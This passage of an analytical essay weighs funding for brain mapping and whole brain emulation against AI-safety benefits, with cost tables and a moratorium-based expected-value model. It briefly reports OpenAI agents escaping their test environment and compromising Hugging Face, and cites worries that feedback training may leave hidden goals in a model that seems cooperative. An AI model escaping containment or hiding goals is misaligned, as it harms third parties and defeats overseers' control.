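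These comparisons exaggerate the shortage because most of the jobs don't require emulation specialists. A mapping facility needs chemists, microscope engineers and programmers, whom it can hire from other fields. More than 150 researchers at 22 institutions worked on the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, according to Princeton University (2025). Experienced leaders are harder to find, and a sudden large gift could simply move them from one laboratory to another.

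Organizations that can use donations well may be scarcer than money. The newsletter Neurotech Futures cites Nan Ransohoff's forecast that the growing wealth of technology companies' owners could bring $37–100 billion a year into philanthropy. Ransohoff thinks far too few organizations are ready to spend it well. The newsletter is a partner of PL Neuro, which invests in neurotechnology and has an interest in attracting such money, but her view is consistent with the small size of the emulation field.

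Marblestone and Payne argue that an FRO is the only realistic choice for their project. An academic laboratory can't easily keep dozens of engineers working on one goal for five years, because its staff need publications and its grants expire. A company couldn't earn enough from an open connectome to justify the cost. Both authors have built their careers around FROs, but their argument is plausible for routine map production.

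Universities and research institutes, however, have a far better record, having led the work on every complete connectome so far. An Austrian institute developed LICONN with help from Google, while E11 Bio has not yet mapped a dense volume as large as a cubic millimetre. Jeff Lichtman told The Transmitter that connectomics began at universities and would never exist if everyone in science were trying to get rich. In the same article, the neurobiologist Jason Shepherd worried that large government programs would take money from curiosity-driven research. Private money avoids that problem only if it adds to existing research funding. University grants suit uncertain questions, such as whether a neuron's behaviour can be predicted from its molecules.

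Companies can raise more than either once they have something to sell. Merge Labs launched in 2026 with $252 million, over 1.5 times the budget of Marblestone and Payne's initiative. It grew partly out of Forest Neurotech, an FRO developing ultrasound brain imaging. But investors can hope to profit from brain interfaces, whereas the value of a connectome is spread across many users. A company might be a good supplier of microscopes or segmentation software to a non-profit that publishes the maps.

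### What a donor adds to existing funding

Identifiable funding for mapping mammal brains is about $50 million a year. BRAIN CONNECTS provides about $30 million of that, and NIH's new call adds $10 million a year from 2027. Bock's grant is $4 million a year, although he will also image other tissue. E11 Bio would spend $5–7 million a year if its budget were average for Convergent's FROs. The total leaves out Google, Wellcome and Janelia, so the real figure is higher.

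A gift of $20 million over five years would therefore raise annual spending by at most 8%. Marblestone and Payne's initiative would raise it by up to 60%, and $1 billion over ten years could triple it. Astera Institute has committed more than $1 billion to research, fellowships and investments over the next decade, but its plans extend well beyond connectomics.

A small gift can have a disproportionately large effect if it fills a funding gap. The Harvard-led hippocampus project received $3.3 million in fiscal year 2024, according to NIH RePORTER. When the government cancelled the grant in 2025, a donor could have kept the federally funded work going for another year for about that amount.

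### How much sooner a connectome or emulation might arrive

The time a gift saves can only be estimated, because nobody can observe both when a result arrives with the gift and when it would have arrived without it. NIH's timetable and Wellcome's recommendation suggest that a mouse connectome would be finished between about 2033 and 2038 without a large private program. A five-year project on Schons's budget that started in 2027 would finish in 2032, saving one to six years. On Marblestone and Payne's schedule, the first mouse connectome would be finished around the end of 2028, saving four to nine years.

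Those subtractions assume that the private plan goes well and the public programs don't change course. If the private project ran three years late, Schons's schedule would save at most three years and perhaps nothing. Better proofreading software or money for the White House's "moonshot" might also bring the public date forward. A reasonable guess is that $200–350 million, spent well, would bring the first mouse connectome forward by one to four years. A $25 million pilot might save some months by showing which method to fund with the larger sum, or it might save no time but prevent an expensive mistake.

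The time saved on a human emulation is even less certain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives an estimate that assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people, will come first. The author expects AGI to then do most of the research needed for emulation, so earlier spending helps only if its results are still useful by that point. The author guesses how many months all spending before AGI would save, then credits the donor with a share of those months in proportion to the donor's share of the spending.

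| Years until AGI | Other spending on emulation before AGI | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by an extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 million | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | $250 million | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | $600 million | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 | $3 billion | 3 | 0.1 |

In the five-year case, the extra $100 million is about 30% of all spending, so the author credits it with saving 30% of one month. The author also estimates savings of 0.15 months for $10 million and 0.5 months for $1 billion, so a hundred times as much money saves only about three times as much time.

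The last column depends entirely on the third, which no measurement supports. If the field's work before AGI saved a year instead of a month in the five-year case, the donor's share would rise from about nine days to about three and a half months. The calculation also counts every dollar equally, although proving a new scanning method would be worth more than repeating existing work.

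## Whether the purchase is worth making for AI safety

Spending $100 million might bring a human emulation forward by only about nine days. The value of those days depends on what an emulation could do for AI safety and whether it would arrive in time. A wiring map might also help on its own, years before anyone can emulate a brain, and that case is easier to make.

### What a map could teach AI developers

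In his 2023 argument for connectomics, Steven Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. In his view, the cortex, the cerebellum and a few other large structures run general learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem do most of the rest, including producing innate drives such as hunger and the social instincts. If engineers build an AI that learns the way the cortex does, its goals will depend on its rewards, so they will need to know how to calculate a reward that produces something like compassion. Byrnes therefore wants neuroscientists to understand the drives first and the cortex much later. He thinks the field is doing the opposite, because researchers with a talent for algorithms mostly study how reward signals change what the brain has learned, and few study how the brain calculates those signals.

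Connectomes could correct this imbalance because they reveal more about drives than about learning. The wiring of an adult cortex mostly records what one animal has learned. It is like the parameters of a trained model, which show only indirectly how the training worked. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialized circuits, and researchers have traced few of them in detail beyond those relevant to well-studied diseases, such as the hunger circuits studied because of obesity. A whole-brain map would include the neglected circuits.

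Marblestone and Payne make a related argument in their IFP proposal. AI companies train chatbots partly on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which shape outward behaviour but may leave hidden goals unchanged. They compare the risk to a sociopath who has learned to seem cooperative. Mammals have several deep brain structures that produce separate and sometimes competing rewards, steering the animals towards bonding, parenting and play. Nobody has mapped the full reward circuitry of any mammal, and the cubic millimetres of cortex mapped so far do not include those structures. Marblestone and Payne hope that comparing species with different social habits will show which features of the circuits matter, and that AI developers can use those features as a reference design.

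A lot would have to go right before a brain map could inform the design of an AI. Drives depend on neuropeptides and their receptors as well as on wiring, and Byrnes expects a map to need much interpretation and probably follow-up experiments. He also worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from a chimpanzee's, which would limit what researchers could learn from a vole. Even if they understood the circuit that rewards a vole for staying near its mate, engineers would still have to work out what to reward in a program that writes software.

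A bigger doubt, raised by AI progress since 2023, is that language models and their successors may become AGI first. The lessons from reward circuits may then apply to a kind of system nobody is building. Byrnes expected language models to level off before they could transform the world, which would leave room for a more brain-like kind of AI. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes major gains by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". The lessons from reward circuits could still be useful, since companies train language models with rewards too, but Marblestone and Payne give no example of a circuit whose discovery would change how a company trains its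 models.

### Emulated people as trusted helpers

The case for emulation starts from a different problem. Nobody knows how to confirm that an AI has good values, whereas people have long experience of judging one another. An emulation of someone known to be honest would start with that person's values, and no one would have to write them down. Advocates have suggested several uses:

- Copies of trusted researchers could work on AI safety.
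- Emulated workers could do jobs that would otherwise go to AI, which would make a ban on more powerful AI less costly and easier to keep.
- An emulated person could become a superintelligence in careful steps, as an alternative to building one from scratch.
- An AI could study an emulation to learn what people value, even if the emulation ran too slowly to be a useful helper.

*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a discussion of one such plan, proposed by the researcher known as davidad. The participants included Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart, and the organizer called the idea "huge if true". One topic was whether barcoding neurons would delay the plan.

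The most detailed sceptical reply is the essay that the $4 billion estimate for a human scan comes from. PulseAugur lists its author as the LessWrong user djbinder. The author thinks emulations would arrive too late, cost too much and not be clearly safer than AI.

The author expects AGI within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10, while Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. Even if AGI did the research, emulation would take roughly another year, and AI would keep improving during that year unless somebody stopped it.

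An emulation that costs $40,000 an hour to run and thinks at one to five times human speed produces an hour of human thought for $8,000–40,000. That is 40 to 200 times the roughly $200 an hour that a senior professional charges. The same processors could run 1,250–2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Emulated workers couldn't take over AI's role in the economy, because 1% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2026 would run only about 20 of them. Engineers might shrink an emulation by training a smaller network to copy it. The author thinks the smaller network could capture a person's next few seconds but doubts that it would capture how their beliefs change over months. Over those longer periods, it might be closer to an imitation than an emulation.

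On trust, the author argues that slightly wrong update rules could act like a drug, so the scan might kill a volunteer and produce "someone who is effectively drunk or insane". Making that person much more intelligent would alter the brain far more than any drug does. Even a perfect copy would face circumstances no human has faced. AI developers can inspect and test a model much more thoroughly than anyone has tested a person. Researchers can learn what people value by interviewing living people, and language models have already absorbed a great deal of human moral reasoning.

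The points about timing and cost are hard to answer as long as AI development continues. The comparison of trustworthiness is less settled. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as quoted by Axios. In August, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused some of its development. So being able to inspect AI has not yet made it trustworthy. But if AGI has to come first, an AI will do most of the work on the emulation, and people who distrust the AI will have reason to distrust the emulation too.

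### The essay's calculation

The author concludes that emulations could matter only under a moratorium, a global halt to developing more powerful AI that lasts long enough for somebody to build emulations. The calculation counts the value of a donor's money only in that case.

Suppose the moratorium has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month, known as its hazard rate. Its chance of surviving for *t* months is then e^(−*ht*), where e is about 2.718, and its expected length is 1/*h* months. Emulations take *T* months to build, and the donor's money shortens this by Δ months. The money changes the outcome only if the moratorium collapses during the months saved, after the emulations are ready on the faster schedule but before they would have been ready on the slower one. The chance of that is

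e^(−*h*(*T* − Δ)) − e^(−*hT*) ≈ *h*Δe^(−*hT*)

If the moratorium is very stable, emulations arrive in time on either schedule. If it is very fragile, they miss it on both. The money does most good when *h* = 1/*T*, meaning that the moratorium's expected length equals the build time. With 0.3 months saved and a build time of 12 months, the maximum is

Δ/(e*T*) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

A real moratorium is unlikely to be exactly the ideal length, so the author uses 0.3%, which is fair. That figure corresponds to an expected length of about four months or about seven years, and any length in between gives a higher one. An expected length of three years, for example, gives 0.6%.

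The calculation needs three more numbers, all of them guesses:

- There is a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle, because copies of trusted people provide a safety benefit that nothing cheaper can.
- If so, there is a 10% chance that the geopolitical situation permits a moratorium.
- If emulations arrive before the moratorium collapses, they reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) by 1,000 basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so this is a reduction of ten percentage points.

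Multiplying everything together gives

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points for $100 million

or 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. At that rate, a billion dollars would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.003 percentage points, or about one chance in 33,000.

The first dollars save the most time, so the same method gives 1.5 basis points per billion dollars for a $10 million gift and 0.05 for a $1 billion gift. The author thinks the smaller gift might be good enough to fund and the larger one falls well short. This implies a funding threshold between 0.3 and 1.5, though the author doesn't state one. The essay has drawn few replies, and no detailed rebuttal seems to have appeared.

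### Changing each input tenfold

The next table shows the result, in basis points per billion dollars, of changing each input alone. The essay's result is 0.3.

| Input | Essay's value | Ten times worse | Result | Ten times better | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved by $100 million | 0.3 months | 0.03 months | 0.03 | 3 months | About 3 |
| Time to build emulations | 12 months | 10 years | 0.03 | 5 weeks | About 3 |
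| Chance that the time saved is decisive | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.03 | 0.9% (the maximum) | 0.9 |
| Chance that emulations are useful | 10% | 1% | 0.03 | 100% | 3 |
| Chance of a moratorium | 10% | 1% | 0.03 | 100% | 3 |
| Reduction in existential risk | 10 percentage points | 1 point | 0.03 | 100 points | 3 |

Most of the favourable values are unachievable. Emulations can't be built in five weeks, because the neurons for the experiments take one to three months to grow. A moratorium is not certain, and emulations can reduce existential risk by 100 percentage points only if disaster is otherwise guaranteed.

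The estimate of time saved could be further off. If all emulation research before AGI saved a year instead of a month in the five-year case, the result would be about 4 basis points per billion. Tripling the chance of a moratorium as well would give about 12. But if emulations had only a 1% chance of being useful and a moratorium only a 1% chance of happening, the result would be 0.003. Because this range is so wide, the calculation is a poor basis for ranking emulation against other donations, though it can help a donor see which assumptions to question.

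### The chance of a moratorium in late 2026

Several events in 2026 are relevant to the 10% chance of a moratorium. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as close to agreeing that they may need to slow down, although none can risk doing so alone. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported that other major developers backed the call, while policymakers' reactions were mixed.

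Governments have also shown that they can restrict access to AI models. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own.

None of this amounts to the moratorium in the calculation. The letter doesn't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He proposes a speed limit instead. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.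 Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Support for a real ban comes mostly from outside the companies. The Center for AI Safety reports that more than 50,000 people signed a 2025 open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence.

A wait of 60 to 90 days is at most a quarter of the time needed to build an emulation. A moratorium expected to last three months would have less than a 2% chance of lasting twelve. Repeated waits could add up to about a year over four to six generations of models. That might let emulations arrive before superintelligence without any moratorium, but the emulations would still have to compete with the AI models already in use.

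Doubling the chance of a moratorium to 20% seems a generous adjustment for all this, and would raise the result to 0.6 basis points per billion. A political movement that slows AI for a few months might later win a longer halt, for example after a serious accident, but the brief slowdown might instead satisfy the demand for a halt.

If AGI is three years away instead of five, the author's estimate of the time saved falls only from 0.3 to 0.25 months, because the donor provides a larger share of a smaller total. The three-year figure probably overstates the value of late spending, because on Schons's schedule a mouse project that starts in 2027 would be unfinished in 2030, and a partly built facility might save no time.

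### Whether cheap scanning changes the answer

In the author's schedule for the period after AGI, learning the update rules takes 3–12 months, testing the method on mice takes 2–4 months, and scanning a human brain takes another 2–4 months. Factories can build the microscopes during the first step. By then AI will trace neurons almost for free, so the proofreading that dominates today's budgets won't affect the finish date. If the price of scanning fell tenfold, the project would save billions of dollars but finish at nearly the same time, because neurons in a dish would mature no faster.

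A donor could try to avoid the wait by paying for a human scan before AGI. That would shorten the later schedule by about three months, ten times as much as in the essay's main case. The scan would therefore be worth about 0.3 basis points in total, and whether to fund it would depend on its price.

| Price of a human scan | Source | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Schons | 0.003 |
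| $10–20 billion | Helmstaedter | 0.015–0.03 |
| $4 billion | The essay's one-year scan | 0.08 |
| $1 billion | The essay's slower scan | 0.3 |
| $100 million | No published estimate | 3 |

So a human scan would have to cost $1 billion to be as good value as the essay's $100 million of general research. Even then, the donor would be taking a large risk, because researchers can't be sure which molecules to label until they know the update rules. Byrnes sees some value in having human connectomes stored before AGI, because emulation would then at least come close to arriving before brain-like AI. But he also lists reasons why emulation might still take years longer.

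Scanning could become the limiting step, most likely because of a shortage of microscopes. To finish scanning in the time it takes to work out the update rules, the project would need 16,000 of the fast light microscopes that the essay assumes if the rules take a year, and 64,000 if they take three months. Manufacturers now make only a few hundred comparable instruments a year. If nobody had built the fast version, a one-year scan with LICONN as demonstrated would need 900,000 microscopes. Scanning would also be the limiting step if the update rules turned out to be easy to work out, for instance because a few general rules cover most neurons or because simulations can replace the experiments.

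The budget could instead be tight. Suppose a project can spend only $1 billion on microscopes at $250,000 each. It buys 4,000, and the scan takes four years. With nine months for the other steps, the emulation is ready after 57 months. If microscopes cost a tenth as much, the scan takes about five months and the emulation is ready after 14 months. The chance that a moratorium expected to last two years will last until the emulation is ready then rises from 9% to 56%. With the essay's other inputs, that improvement is worth about 4.7 basis points, more than 150 times what the author expects from $100 million.

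This is the best case for cheap scanning, but it assumes that governments would maintain a global moratorium for the sake of emulation while refusing to spend another few billion dollars to finish it sooner. A shortage of microscopes is a more plausible cause of delay, so a donor who wants to speed up scanning should pay to prove that a fast design works and worry less about the price per brain.

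### Whether the research could speed up AI

Some people think emulation would be good for the world but that research towards it would do harm. One of them argues that any project will first produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how a neuron learns or a working piece of cortex. AI companies could use these long before anyone had a complete and recognizably human mind, since copying a useful part is easier than copying everything. On this view, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem makes the world more dangerous, and the benefit comes only at the very end.

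The critic considers several ways to avoid this and rejects them. A secret project would have to prevent leaks for many years while employing many kinds of specialist. A model of the brain's electrical activity without any learning would reveal little, but it would behave like a person for perhaps a minute, making it about as useful as a language model. Researchers could use machine learning to fill gaps in their data, but that would add parts that work without being human, and human values were the reason for choosing emulation. At least one company would also have a use for the findings. By the critic's account, Flourish has $500 million in funding and is looking for the brain's core algorithm.

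The critic is less worried about connectomics, and partly accepts Byrnes's view that wiring maps reveal little about learning. So the most dangerous spending is the work on update rules, which is only one part of an emulation budget. Those rules also determine the date in the essay's model. The research that would speed up emulation the most is therefore also the most likely to help AI companies.

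The essay's author thinks the effect on AI is tiny. The essay lists 20 major innovations in deep learning. Neuroscience was a direct cause of two, the neural network itself (1958) and the convolutional network (1989), and had a weak connection to five more. The author estimates that neuroscience now contributes about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's worldwide spending on the relevant research:

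0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

The high estimate is four days. This would not reassure the critic. Emulation research has so far produced little worth taking, so its history is no evidence of what would happen if it got close to succeeding.

By the essay's own figures, the benefit is so small that losing a day of preparation, which the author calls negligible, could outweigh it. If $100 million lowers existential risk by 0.03 basis points and brings AGI forward by 0.8 days, the two effects cancel out when each lost day adds about 0.04 basis points of risk, or 0.14 percentage points per year. Anyone who thinks another year of preparation would lower the risk by a full percentage point should expect the harm to be about seven times the benefit. Calls to slow AI down make little sense unless extra time is quite valuable, so people who agree with them should take this comparison seriously.

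The harm may also be zero, which the author considers the single most likely value. Companies built successful language models with little help from brain research, which supports that view. It also weakens Byrnes's case, since his hope and the critic's fear both depend on developers building AI that learns like a brain.

### What reward-circuit maps are worth at different prices

For a donor who wants maps of reward circuits, scanning and tracing are most of the purchase, so cheaper methods improve the value directly. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of that value. A simple formula for the benefit per dollar is

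*pr*/*C*

where *p* is the chance that the maps lead to a better way of training AI in time to matter, *r* is the reduction in existential risk if they do, and *C* is the cost. The table uses a 1% chance and a reduction of ten basis points, purely as an illustration.

| Purchase | Cost | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| One mouse brain, proofread by hand (Payne) | $8.1–22.1 billion | 0.005–0.01 |
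| First mouse brain (Schons) | $180–340 million | 0.3–0.6 |
| Five brains (Marblestone and Payne) | $150 million | 0.7 |
| One more mouse brain at an existing facility (Schons) | $30–90 million | 1–3 |

The table includes no extra benefit from mapping several species instead of one, although comparing species is central to Marblestone and Payne's argument. For someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand, every result would be a tenth as large.

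AI's help with tracing neurons matters much more here than for emulation, because the donor has to pay for the tracing before AGI arrives. An 80-fold cut in proofreading would lower the cost of an electron microscopy map to $1.2–1.4 billion and make it roughly 7 to 16 times better value. Further progress might make the same map much cheaper in two years, but waiting lowers *p*. If AGI arrives at the end of 2029, Marblestone and Payne's first mouse map would leave about a year to interpret the circuits and test the idea on an AI model, and Schons's map would come too late.

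A smaller purchase would suit this purpose better because Byrnes's argument concerns the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are a minority of the mouse brain and would cost less to image. A team could use light microscopes to map those regions first and label the main neuropeptides and receptors. Many fibres would cross the boundary of the mapped region, so the team would miss some of the inputs. Before paying for this scan, the donor could ask researchers at an AI company which findings would change how they train a model, since it won't help if they can't name any.
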